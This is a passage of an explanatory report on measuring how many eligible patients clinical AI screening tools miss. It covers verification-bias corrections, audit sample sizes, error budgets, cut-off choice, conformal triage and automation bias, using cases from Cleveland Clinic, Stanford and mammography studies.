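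The estimate also covers only patients with an amyloid code. Trejeeve Martyn, the cardiologist who led the study of the tool, describes ATTR-CM as an unrecognised cause of heart failure in older adults (Borfitz, 2026, *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials*). Patients whose doctors never suspected the disease have no code, so the tool never screened their records. The tool's sensitivity among everyone in the health system who could have joined the trial must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

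The comparison with routine screening is more informative. Routine screening had found 14 patients in the previous 90 days. The tool and its reviewers found 30 who were ready to recruit, 29 of them new. Some of the 29 may have become eligible only late in that period, but routine screening had found at most about a third of the 43 patients now known. An investigator confirmed each patient, so this result doesn't depend on the tool's sensitivity.

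The speed comparison is weaker. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026) reports that seven patients enrolled through the tool over six days, compared with ten through routine screening over 90 days. But the tool was first used three months into the trial and searched the patient records that had accumulated, whereas routine screening depended largely on who came to clinic. A second search a week later would presumably have found far fewer patients. Cleveland Clinic has also invested in Dyania and may profit from sales of the tool.

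The 14 patients found the old way could have been a further test of the tool. Only one of them was among the tool's 30, and the hospital's account does not explain what happened to the other 13. Ten patients had already consented to the trial when the tool started, so the team may have left them out. If the tool did assess those 13 and rejected them on medical grounds, that would be a much worse result than two errors in 200.

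### When there are too few misses to count

The Begg-Greenes correction is sound on average, but it magnifies chance variation in the sample. In the scan example, 5 of the 40 people biopsied after a normal scan had cancer. Cronin and Vickers reran the correction with fewer cancers among those 40. Estimated sensitivity rose from 57% with five cancers to 63% with four, 69% with three, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. One patient in a study of 500 can change the estimate by more than ten percentage points, because each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten in the correction.

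A corrected sensitivity of 100% may therefore mean only that the check happened to find no misses. Cronin and Vickers found an example in a study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening. Of 435 women, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no disease that the swab had missed. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single miss would have reduced it to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 misses and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which changes by only three points if the number of misses is changed to 25 or 40.

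Checking more patients helps only if it finds more of the patients the test missed. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients with a test whose true AUC, the measure of ranking ability from the previous section, was 0.75. When researchers checked 10% of patients, mainly those with high scores, the corrected AUC was usually between 0.58 and 0.86, about as imprecise as in a fully checked study of 100 patients. In another version, they checked 60% of patients but almost nobody with a low score, and the range was nearly as wide, from 0.55 to 0.82.

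Published error rates can understate how many patients a tool misses. *An online tool for correcting verification bias when validating electronic phenotyping algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which a search of 1,100 health records flags 100. Researchers read 50 flagged charts and 50 unflagged ones, a common design, and find 49 eligible patients among the flagged charts and 3 among the unflagged. The search's sensitivity is 0.94 before correction and 0.62 after correcting for the much smaller share of unflagged charts that were read.

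The paper is right up to this point, and it shows how misleading equal samples can be. But its 95% range for the corrected figure, 0.55 to 0.68, is far too narrow. Three misses in 50 charts are consistent with between about 1% and 17% of unflagged patients being eligible, which puts sensitivity between about 0.37 and 0.89.

### How many unflagged charts to read

Anyone planning an audit should start from the number of misses it needs to find, and work back to the number of charts. If *S* is a rough guess at the tool's sensitivity and *w* is the acceptable margin of error on either side, then:

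Misses to find ≈ (1.96 × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *w*)²

This formula simplifies the one in Arifin and Yusof by leaving out the small uncertainty about the flagged patients. Dividing its result by the false omission rate gives the number of charts.

The invented tool from the earlier sections has a sensitivity of 0.9, and 10% of patients are eligible. To measure its sensitivity to within five percentage points, the hospital has to find about 12 misses, meaning eligible patients the tool didn't flag. One unflagged patient in 73 is a miss, so the hospital has to read about 900 unflagged charts. If only 1% of patients were eligible, one unflagged patient in 793 would be a miss, and the hospital would have to read almost 10,000 charts. At Stanford, measuring sensitivity to within three points would require finding about 62 misses, which would mean reading about 1,900 of the 4,611 Negatives.

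Sampling flagged and unflagged patients separately, and correcting for this afterwards, is usually better than sampling everyone at random. Bhasin and colleagues calculate that 500 random patients would include about 10 with a disease that affects 2% of people. If the tool flagged 9 of those 10, its sensitivity could still be anywhere between 0.60 and almost 1.

Sometimes a hospital only wants assurance that sensitivity isn't below some floor. The Cleveland tool found 43 suitable patients, so its sensitivity would be below 90% if it had missed five or more. If the hospital reads a share *a* of the rejected charts, the chance of overlooking any given missed patient is 1 − *a*, and the chance of overlooking all five is about (1 − *a*)⁵. To be assured that sensitivity is at least 90%, with less than a 5% chance of overlooking all five, the hospital has to read 45% of the rejected charts, or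 about 650, and find no missed patients. With 200 charts, the chance of overlooking all five is 47%, so finding no missed patients would have been only weak evidence that sensitivity was at least 90%.

A hospital can find missed patients with less work by reading a larger share of the charts where misses are likely. Suppose a tool leaves 730 patients unflagged, including 10 it should have flagged, and 8 of those 10 are among the 130 patients who scored just below the threshold. Reading 330 charts at random would uncover four or five misses. Reading all 130 borderline charts and a random 200 of the other 600 would take the same effort and uncover eight or nine. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditors would count each miss found among the 200 as three, because they read only a third of the charts in that group.

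They can't skip the second group, though. A tool may give a very low score to an eligible patient whose key note is missing, and an audit can reveal that kind of error only if low-scoring patients have a known chance of selection. For the same reason, a computer should choose the charts from the complete list of unflagged patients, including any whom a scheduling rule excluded before the model ran. A form that clinicians fill in when they have time, as at Stanford, is useful for spotting faults but isn't an audit.

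### When the checkers are wrong

Checking everyone removes verification bias, but the people doing the checking can still make mistakes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, tested a tool for finding dangerous lesions in photographs of the mouth. The 602 participants attended community screening events in eastern Taiwan, and three specialists examined all 4,283 usable photographs, regardless of the tool's results.

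The tool gave 68 lesions its highest rating, red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the tool had not rated red. The negative predictive value was 99.9%, but the sensitivity was only 75% (range 51% to 90%).

The true sensitivity may be lower still, because the specialists could see the tool's ratings. Liu and colleagues told them to search every image for lesions the tool had missed, but a reassuring rating can make a doubtful patch look harmless. The three specialists agreed closely before they discussed any cases (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this is weaker evidence that they were right because all three had seen the same ratings. For the invented tool, if auditors who can see its output overlook half of the 10 patients it missed, its measured sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

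Careless errors by auditors can instead make the tool's sensitivity look too low. Suppose auditors can't see the label and recognise every eligible patient, but wrongly call 1% of ineligible patients eligible. Most ineligible patients are unflagged, so most of these mistakes look like misses by the tool. When 10% of patients are eligible, measured sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.84. When 1% are eligible, it drops to 0.55, because false misses far outnumber real ones. At Stanford, the eight mistaken Yeses were only 1.4% of the answers for Negatives but two-fifths of the supposed misses.

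A second reader should therefore recheck every apparent miss, as Wang and colleagues did. But rechecking only the disagreements favours the tool, because the recheck can remove false misses from the count without adding real ones that both the tool and the physician overlooked. Nobody rechecked the 571 Negatives that Stanford's physicians agreed with. Before they had the tool, those physicians recognised only 55% of eligible patients. If they did no better among the Negatives, the tool missed 20 patients rather than the 11 confirmed, and the estimate falls back from 0.92 to about 0.86.

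A better audit mixes flagged and unflagged charts and applies the same test to both. Two clinicians read each chart separately without seeing the tool's output, and a third checks some of the charts on which they agree. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a bias that arises when patients with positive results get a better reference test than patients with negative ones, which makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A hospital introduces this bias if it reads every flagged chart closely but counts an unflagged patient as missed only when a late referral turns up.

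Sometimes there is no right answer about whether a patient is eligible. Wang and colleagues reread the charts of 15 flagged patients whom physicians had turned down as not complex enough and whom the service never saw. They attributed six of these decisions to physician error and the other nine to practice style, since some surgical teams are comfortable managing such patients alone. In cases like these, a hospital can calculate sensitivity twice, first counting only patients whom every chart reviewer considers eligible and then counting anyone whom at least one reviewer does. If the two results are far apart, the criterion is too vague to establish how many patients the tool misses.

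### Which patients does it miss?

Of the 30 patients found through the tool at Cleveland Clinic, 11 were Black, compared with one of the 14 found by routine screening. Eighteen of the 30 were already connected to a heart failure specialist, compared with 13 of the 14. This is good evidence that the tool reached people the clinics had not reached.

These figures don't show that the tool is equally sensitive for everyone, because they describe only the patients it found. To compare sensitivity between groups, the hospital would also need to know how many eligible patients the tool rejected in each group. The audit found only two errors, which is too few to break down by group.

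The remedy is to sample unflagged patients within each group and run the Begg-Greenes correction separately for each. Comparing false omission rates is not enough, because they also depend on how common eligibility is in each group. For example, an inherited form of ATTR-CM is more common among Black patients in the United States. If a larger share of Black patients are eligible, a larger share of unflagged Black patients will be eligible too, even if the tool is equally sensitive for both groups.

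Smaller differences in sensitivity between groups take more patients to detect. In the previous section, a tool's sensitivity was 0.7 for most patients and 0.3 for people with thin records. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the usual standard for sample sizes, requires about 24 eligible patients in each group. Detecting a difference between 0.9 and 0.8 requires about 200 in each. A single hospital may never have that many eligible patients for a rare disease.

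Evaluators can avoid reading thousands of unflagged charts by running the tool on patients already known to be eligible, such as those a specialist found by another route, using their records from before they were identified. The share the tool flags is an estimate of its sensitivity. But somebody has already noticed these patients, so their records are probably better than average, and the estimate will tend to be too high for the patients the tool is most likely to miss.

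Ordinary audits can also miss eligible patients whose records are incomplete. If another hospital treated a patient's heart failure and the chart doesn't mention it, neither the tool nor an auditor reading the same chart can find it. The tool rejects the patient, and the auditor marks the rejection as correct. As a result, measured sensitivity can appear highest where the records are least complete. To check for this, a hospital needs to get information from outside the chart for at least a small sample of patients, for example by telephoning them or requesting records from elsewhere. It can then compare the tool's sensitivity for patients who have many notes with its sensitivity for patients who have few.

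Liu and colleagues did not record patients' age, sex, or use of tobacco, alcohol or betel quid, so they can't tell whether the four missed lesions belonged to a particular kind of patient. They also excluded 533 of 4,816 photographs (11%), mostly for poor quality. Long-term betel chewing can make it hard to open the mouth, so some of the unusable photographs may have come from people at high risk. If the tool can't assess a patient and nobody else examines them, an audit should count that patient as unflagged.

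## How much error should be allowed, and where does it arise?

Once a hospital has estimated how many eligible patients it misses, it has to decide whether that number is acceptable and, if not, what to fix. Software engineers face a similar decision about failed requests to a website, and many use an error budget to make it. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* defines the budget as one minus the reliability target. A service with a target of 99.9% that receives a million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service uses up its budget, its engineers switch from building new features to improving stability.

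The term has no settled meaning in medicine. Here it means limits on the number of missed patients and needless reviews over a given period. The limits are agreed in advance and divided among the steps that cause these errors.

Medicine already has limits on individual kinds of error. Emergency doctors commonly aim for fewer than 1% of the chest pain patients they send home to have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event within a month. American breast screening programmes try to recall between 5% and 12% of women for further tests, to limit false alarms. In 2014 the World Health Organization set minimum targets for a tuberculosis triage test, a cheap first test used to decide who needs a laboratory test. The triage test should detect at least 90% of people with the disease and correctly rule it out in at least 70% of people without it.

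Targets like these apply only to the test. If a tool with exactly that accuracy screened 10,000 patients, 200 of whom met the criterion, it would miss 20 of those 200 and send 3,120 patients to the reviewers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many charts the reviewers can read and on what happens to patients before and after the tool runs.

### A budget for 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients a month, and 200 of them meet the criterion. It decides to accept at most 40 missed patients and to review at most 800 charts, which takes about 133 hours at ten minutes a chart. The hospital can miss an eligible patient at any of five steps. Each percentage in the table applies to the patients who got through the steps above it.

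| Step | Share lost | Patients lost | Extra patients found if the hospital halves this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is incomplete | 5% | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| The written criteria are incomplete | 5% | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| The model makes a mistake | 4% | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| The reviewer wrongly rejects the patient | 6% | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Nobody acts in time | 3% | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The hospital finds 200 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.97 = 158 patients and misses 42, two more than the limit it agreed to. The model catches 96% of the patients it has the information to recognise and causes only about a sixth of the misses, so the hospital would still miss 35 patients with a perfect model. It would find five more patients a month by halving the reviewers' error and three more by halving the model's.

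The tool has to be specific enough to keep reviews within the limit of 800 charts a month. It flags about 173 eligible patients, so it can also flag up to 627 of the 9,800 patients who don't meet the criterion. That requires a specificity of about 93.6%. Each percentage point below that adds 98 reviews a month, so at 90% the reviewers would have 1,153 charts to read. If they couldn't read them all, they would miss some eligible patients whose charts went unread.

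The two limits also restrict how the hospital can reduce errors. It could reduce the model's misses by flagging patients on weaker evidence, but this tool is already at its review limit. Completing the records or helping reviewers make fewer mistakes would find more patients with few extra false alarms.

### Where Stanford's errors arose

The percentages above are invented, but Wang and colleagues traced the apparent errors of SCM Navigator, Stanford's surgical triage tool, to their causes. Physicians wanted to see 19 patients whom the tool had labelled Negative. Seven of these had a problem that the criteria left out, such as active substance use. Two had a missing or incomplete anaesthetist's note. The language model missed a qualifying condition that was clearly in the note in only two cases.

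The other eight were not really the tool's misses. Three patients belonged to an outside physician group, three Yeses looked like wrong clicks, and two patients developed complications only after the tool had run. That leaves 11 misses, seven of them from incomplete criteria. With so few cases, the true share due to criteria could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%, and the model's share from 2% to 52%. Even so, the criteria are the obvious place to start, because adding a condition to a prompt is quick. (It will also produce more flags.)

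Physicians also rejected 203 patients whom the tool had flagged. The largest group, 76 patients, met a criterion but weren't complex enough in the physician's view. Another 52 were patients the hospitalists don't cover, because of the level of care they needed (often intensive care) or the surgical service they were under. Nobody had written these exclusions into the tool. Adding them would have raised its specificity among the answered cases from 74% to 80% without changing the model. A further 21 false alarms came from unreliable data, such as an operation that became an outpatient procedure on the day.

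Some of the 76 weren't false alarms. Wang and colleagues found six eligible patients among 15 whom the service never saw, and another six among 15 whom it saw later. At that rate, physicians wrongly rejected about 30 eligible patients while confirming 284, an error rate of nearly 10%.

Scaled up to all cases, as in the previous section, the samples imply that physicians wrongly rejected about 100 patients and the tool missed about 86. The language model's own mistakes account for about 16 of those 86. The figures are rough because the samples were small, and some of the rejected patients got their hospitalist later. Still, the figures suggest that a better language model would have helped Stanford's patients less than better criteria or more careful review.

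### Choosing one cut-off

A hospital can set a tool's threshold, or cut-off, by first deciding how many misses to allow. *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* (2024) describes software whose developers chose the cut-off that detected 99% of cancers in a validation set, with 97% as an alternative. The hospital then counts how many patients its chosen cut-off would flag. If that number is above its review limit, no cut-off satisfies both limits, and the hospital needs a better tool, more reviewers or a different limit on misses.

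A hospital can also set the cut-off by how many reviews it can handle. An urban clinic in the United States used Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, to offer same-day reading to women whose risk was in the top 10%. MDLinx's *AI helps accelerate breast cancer diagnosis for high-risk women* reports that the researchers first ran the model on more than 114,000 old mammograms to make sure it wouldn't overload the clinic. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* reports that in live use it flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms (12.7%), about a quarter more than the planned 10%. Only 100 women took up the faster service, so the excess may not have mattered there. A clinic that had to review every flagged mammogram would have needed to raise the cut-off or find more staff.

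In rule-out use, where nobody reads the cases below the cut-off, the choice matters more. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, worked out what would have happened if Mirai had ruled out some of 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of which came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. They distinguish three versions of the false omission rate:

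- The gross rate is the share of ruled-out women who have cancer.
- The net rate leaves out cancers that radiologists had missed anyway when they read those mammograms.
- The adjusted net rate also gives credit for extra cancers that radiologists might find among the mammograms they still read.

The net rate is the one that compares the tool with baseline practice. The table shows the counts for two possible cut-offs.

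| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed among the remaining mammograms | 129 | 66 |

Radiologists might find some of the cancers in the last row, since they would have fewer mammograms to read and would know that the software had selected those for review. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate this with a detection rate of 30%. At the lower cut-off, finding 30% of the 129 cancers would more than make up for the 30 lost, and finding 23% would be enough to break even. At the higher cut-off, the programme would miss 75 more cancers than before even if radiologists found all 66.

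The 30% is hypothetical, and the result depends on it. If radiologists find no extra cancers, even the cautious cut-off means 30 more missed cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial of 31,301 women that provides some evidence that radiologists can find more. Software excluded the low-risk examinations from human reading, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But the software may also have helped radiologists read the remaining examinations, and they recalled nearly 15% more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

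The cut-off of 0.20 comes from a standard statistical rule called Youden's J, which picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Bernstein and colleagues call it "mathematically optimal", which is true only if missing a cancer is as bad as 131 needless readings, because the rule weights the two percentages equally and there were 131 women without cancer for each woman with it. Moving from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings and misses another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or one for every 397 readings saved. A hospital that would read 400 mammograms to find one more cancer should stay at 0.05.

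### Two cut-offs with an uncertain middle

A hospital can also set two cut-offs. Patients above the upper one go straight to treatment or further tests, patients below the lower one need no review, and clinicians review everyone in between. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-offs using two targets supplied by clinicians: the lowest acceptable positive predictive value for acting on a high score, and the lowest acceptable negative predictive value for not reviewing a patient with a low score. Stricter targets push the cut-offs apart and leave more patients for clinicians to review.

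One study compared two commercial mammography tools on 1,000 cases, 40% of them cancers. The first tool ranked patients better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.882. But when the tools had to rule women out without missing any cancers, the first could clear only 167 women, while the second cleared 290. AUC gives little weight to the lowest scores, which are what matter for ruling people out.

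Finding no cancers among 290 women doesn't guarantee there will be none among the next 290. The true rate could still be about 1%, or somewhat higher because Kim and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same cases. When they treated any missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy they calculated for the first tool was to rule nobody out.

Predictive value targets must also be set carefully when eligible patients are rare. The hospital with 10,000 patients leaves 9,200 of them unflagged, including 27 who are eligible, so its error budget corresponds to a negative predictive value of 99.7%. A target of 95% would permit 460 misses, more than the hospital's total of 200 eligible patients.

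### Conformal triage

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, offer a way to choose two cut-offs with a statistical guarantee, even if the hospital knows nothing about how the model works. The procedure is:

1. Collect recent local cases whose true status is known, and run the model on them.
2. For each possible lower cut-off, count the cases below it that the model would wrongly clear. Then calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given so few cases.
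3. Choose the highest cut-off for which this cautious estimate stays within the allowed error, both there and at every lower cut-off.
4. Do the same from the top for the upper cut-off, and label everyone in between uncertain.

The predictive values in both groups will then meet their targets with high probability, provided that future patients resemble the local cases and those cases are labeled correctly. The guarantee applies to each group on average, so it can fail for a minority of patients whose records or scans are unusual.

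The team tested the method on a model for detecting bleeding and other serious abnormalities in head scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. They calibrated it on 3,000 scans, using labels taken from the radiologists' reports. The method produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single cut-off that had a negative predictive value of 95%, and left 14% of scans uncertain.

The method did less well for patients in the low-risk group. One version aimed for 95% of this group to have no abnormality. On 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled, it achieved only 89.3%, so about twice as many patients had an abnormality as the target allowed. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels. They say the routine reports had missed some abnormalities, so the method learned to count those scans as normal. Even on scans labelled in the same way as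 the calibration scans, two of the three versions fell slightly short, at 94.2% and 94.7%.

Stanford's clinicians overlooked 45% of eligible patients. A hospital with a similar record would repeat this mistake on a larger scale if it calibrated a tool on its own past decisions. Calibration would then guarantee only that the tool rarely misses patients whom the clinicians would have found.

Strict targets also require more work. In the version that met its target, raising the required negative predictive value from 95% to 97% increased the uncertain group from 19% of scans to 65%. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.29% of unflagged patients are eligible, as the budget above requires, the hospital would need more than 1,000 correctly labelled low-scoring charts, none from an eligible patient.

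### Who sets the limits?

At present, software companies mostly decide how much error to allow. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, asked physicians and the public instead. In 2025 they posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. They described how well people currently perform three tasks and asked how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or refer needlessly.

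In the chest pain example, a nurse refers 84 of every 100 patients with an emergency. Physicians wanted an AI to refer 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50. The pattern was similar in the other two examples, on sore throats and on reading heart tracings.

These answers are a useful measure of expectations but would make a poor purchasing rule. An AI that referred 90 of the emergencies and 50 of the others would be better than the nurse on both counts, yet it would fail both groups' standards. A hospital that rejected it for that reason would keep missing 16 emergencies in 100 instead of 10. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

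The demand for no misses is a problem because respondents didn't have to weigh it against its drawbacks. "It is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease", Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, since it can call everyone sick. People might answer differently if the question stated how many extra hours in a waiting room, or how many needless tests, it would take to catch each additional emergency.

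Other groups also have high standards, but they disagree with each other. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of earlier interviews and surveys, found no common minimum standard. Some people wanted the software to work flawlessly, while some researchers distrusted very high accuracy figures.

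Current practice is a better starting point for setting limits on error. The people who set the limits should know how many patients the hospital misses now, how many charts its reviewers can read, and what a miss leads to. They should include some of those reviewers and some patients, because false alarms add to reviewers' work and misses can harm patients. Google's *Embracing Risk* notes that makers of safety-critical systems usually build the tolerated risk into the definition of the product. For a hospital, that would mean agreeing on the limits before choosing the software, so that nobody is tempted to fit them to what the software can do.

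### From a target to a required accuracy

Even after a hospital has set a target, it doesn't know how accurate the software must be, because that depends on how often staff follow it and how often they are right when they don't. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulated this. With *R* for the chance that a nurse follows the AI, *A* for the AI's accuracy and *c* for the nurse's accuracy when deciding alone:

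Error = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *c*)

Tajima's main results use only the first half of the formula. To keep errors below 10%, inexperienced nurses on complex tasks would need an AI that is at least 89% accurate, compared with 81% for nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks. For errors below 20%, the figures are 78% and 54%. But leaving out the second half assumes that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI, in which case they wouldn't need it.

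In the simulation, experienced nurses on simple tasks overrule even a perfect AI about 43% of the time. By the full formula, if they are right in 80% of those cases, the error rate can't fall below 8.6%, however good the AI is. If they are right in 70% or fewer, no AI can bring the error rate below 10%.

None of these numbers should go into a hospital's policy. Tajima estimated how reliance rises with accuracy from experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and task difficulty. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, which a budget has to count separately. But the floor exists regardless of the speed-dating data, because it follows from the same arithmetic that left 35 patients missed in the worked budget even with a perfect model.

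### When the budget is overspent

The hospital should first check whether its process really misses more patients than the limit allows. If it has improved the process so that it misses 37 of 200 patients in an average month, it will still exceed the monthly limit of 40 about a quarter of the time by chance alone. A process that misses 42 on average will stay within that limit in about 40% of months. Over a year, with a limit of 480, the better process will exceed the limit only about 3% of the time. Monthly counts are therefore good for spotting sudden failures, while longer periods are better for judging whether the process stays within the limit. Auditing only a sample of charts adds uncertainty.

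If a missed patient comes to serious harm, or a software update stops the tool from reading one clinic's notes, the hospital needs to act that day, without waiting for a count of errors.

If errors really do exceed the allowed amount, the next job is to find out which step caused the excess, as Wang and colleagues did with the 19 Negatives. Monitoring software can help with part of this. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that warns clinicians when confidence in an output is low and helps developers diagnose failures and retrain the model. That could reduce the model's 7 misses in the worked example, but it's unlikely to help with the 10 patients whose reviewer said no. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends also tracking whether clinicians use a tool as intended and whether patients benefit.

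According to the reference site sysdesign-wiki, a software team that has used up its error budget stops releasing new features. This works because changes are a major cause of failure, including roughly 70% of outages at Google. A hospital's misses often have other causes, so freezing updates could delay the repair. A closer equivalent is to stop expanding the tool to new wards, and to stop cutting back on other ways of finding patients, until the misses are back within the limit. In the meantime, the hospital can lower the cut-off and pay for the extra reviews, or have staff read the charts of the patients most likely to be missed.

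Switching the tool off is sometimes right, but it isn't always safer. If clinicians without the tool would find 55% of the 200 eligible patients, they would miss 90. Shutting it down because it had missed 42 would then more than double the number of missed patients. The limit for switching the tool off is separate and higher, close to the number clinicians would miss without it.

### Does a budget excuse avoidable harm?

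Some clinicians will find the idea of an error budget distasteful. A budget of 40 missed patients sounds like permission to miss 40, and once a committee has approved the number, the 39th patient may attract less concern than they should. The comparison with software makes this worse, because a patient who misses the chance of treatment often can't try again, as a user can when a web page fails to load. Engineers also use leftover budget to release software faster, but nobody should take more risks with patients because few were missed that month.

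The usual answer is that some patients are missed whether or not anyone writes down a limit, as happened at Stanford before it had a tool. A hospital could meet a limit of zero only if it reviewed every patient and its reviewers never made mistakes.

This answer justifies having a limit, but the hospital should still act on misses below it. If the hospital discovers that its criteria leave out substance use, it should add substance use, even if it missed only 20 patients that month. If it finds an eligible patient whom the tool missed, it owes them the same care and explanation whether they were the 5th patient missed or the 45th. The budget is for deciding when the whole process has become unacceptable and which repairs to make first when the staff can't make them all.

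A single total also gives a delayed routine referral the same weight as a missed cancer, and it can hide harm to one group of patients. The harms and groups that matter most need their own limits.

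## How do clinicians respond when the tool is wrong?

In the worked budget above, the review step lost more eligible patients than any other. The budget used a fixed error rate for reviewers, but a clinician's accuracy depends partly on what the software shows them. Reviewers repeat the tool's mistakes when they trust it too much and reject correctly flagged patients when they trust it too little.

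Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead to an omission error, in which a clinician fails to act because the tool was silent, or a commission error, in which a clinician acts wrongly because of something the tool put forward. At Stanford, a hospitalist who skimmed the chart of a patient labelled Negative and overlooked heart failure would be making an omission error. One who accepted an Affirmative without noticing that the stroke in the quotation was the patient's father's would be making a commission error. (A Negative label is strictly an output, but it works like silence because it gives the reviewer nothing in particular to check.)

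Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who attribute the bias to people putting less effort into finding other information and thinking it through when they get automated cues.

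Searching less is one possible mechanism. Another is anchoring, in which people start from the tool's answer and adjust too little, or abandon a correct view of their own. Clinicians may also be reassured when the tool gives no alert, which *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) calls "AI omission trust". The paper has no data on this, but its argument is plausible. The more clinicians trust a detector, the more readily they assume that no alert means there is nothing to find, so omission errors should become more likely as a tool builds up a good record. The harm is also hard to trace, because an incident report will show only that a clinician overlooked something.

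When the invented tool from the earlier sections doesn't flag a patient, the chance that the patient is eligible drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 73, so a clinician can reasonably spend less time on that chart. The clinician is showing bias if they relax more than those odds justify.

### When the tool misses something

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how experienced readers are affected when AI software marks nothing. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme looked at 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with software from the company Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and gives each a score of up to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong in almost half of them, missing 14 of the 40 cancers and marking 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

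On the 14 cancers the software missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six. These readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

The eye tracking somewhat supports the idea that readers searched less. On the missed cancers, fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. But this 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers found about half as many cancers. Some readers may well have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark.

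With AI, specificity on the 14 normal mammograms with a false alarm rose from 21% to 39%. The median reader correctly cleared five or six of these women, up from three without AI. Readers who obeyed the software would have recalled more of them, so the result seems encouraging about commission errors. Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to readers' judgement.

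A less comforting possibility is that the readers were following the software on these cases, reassured by its low scores, rather than resisting it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the normal mammograms, on which the software had placed two marks with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. A reader who is worried about a spot may take a score as low as 35 as a sign that the spot is harmless.

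Another problem is that every reader used the AI in the second session. The median reader recalled fewer women in both kinds of case that time, so readers may have become less willing to recall anyone. Recalls of the women with false alarms fell by 18 percentage points, and a general fall of that size would account for more than half of the 32-point fall for the missed cancers. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown whether recalls fell anyway.

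Other experiments support the same conclusion, though. *The message matters*, a study of searches in which cancers are rare, reviews earlier work on computer-aided detection, the older generation of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. When the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed it more often than they did without the software. A year before Taib's study, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced an eye-tracking study which found that AI improved detection and helped readers devote more attention to suspicious areas. These findings are compatible, because readers who give more attention to marked areas have less for the rest of the scan.

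In the second section, a tool with a sensitivity of 0.6 raised the share of eligible patients a hospital found from 55% to 76%, as long as clinicians stayed just as watchful. If their chance of finding an unflagged patient instead fell from 55% to about 30%, the same proportional drop as in Taib's experiment, the hospital would find 66%. The tool would still help, but omission errors would remove almost half of the gain.

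### When the tool gives a wrong answer

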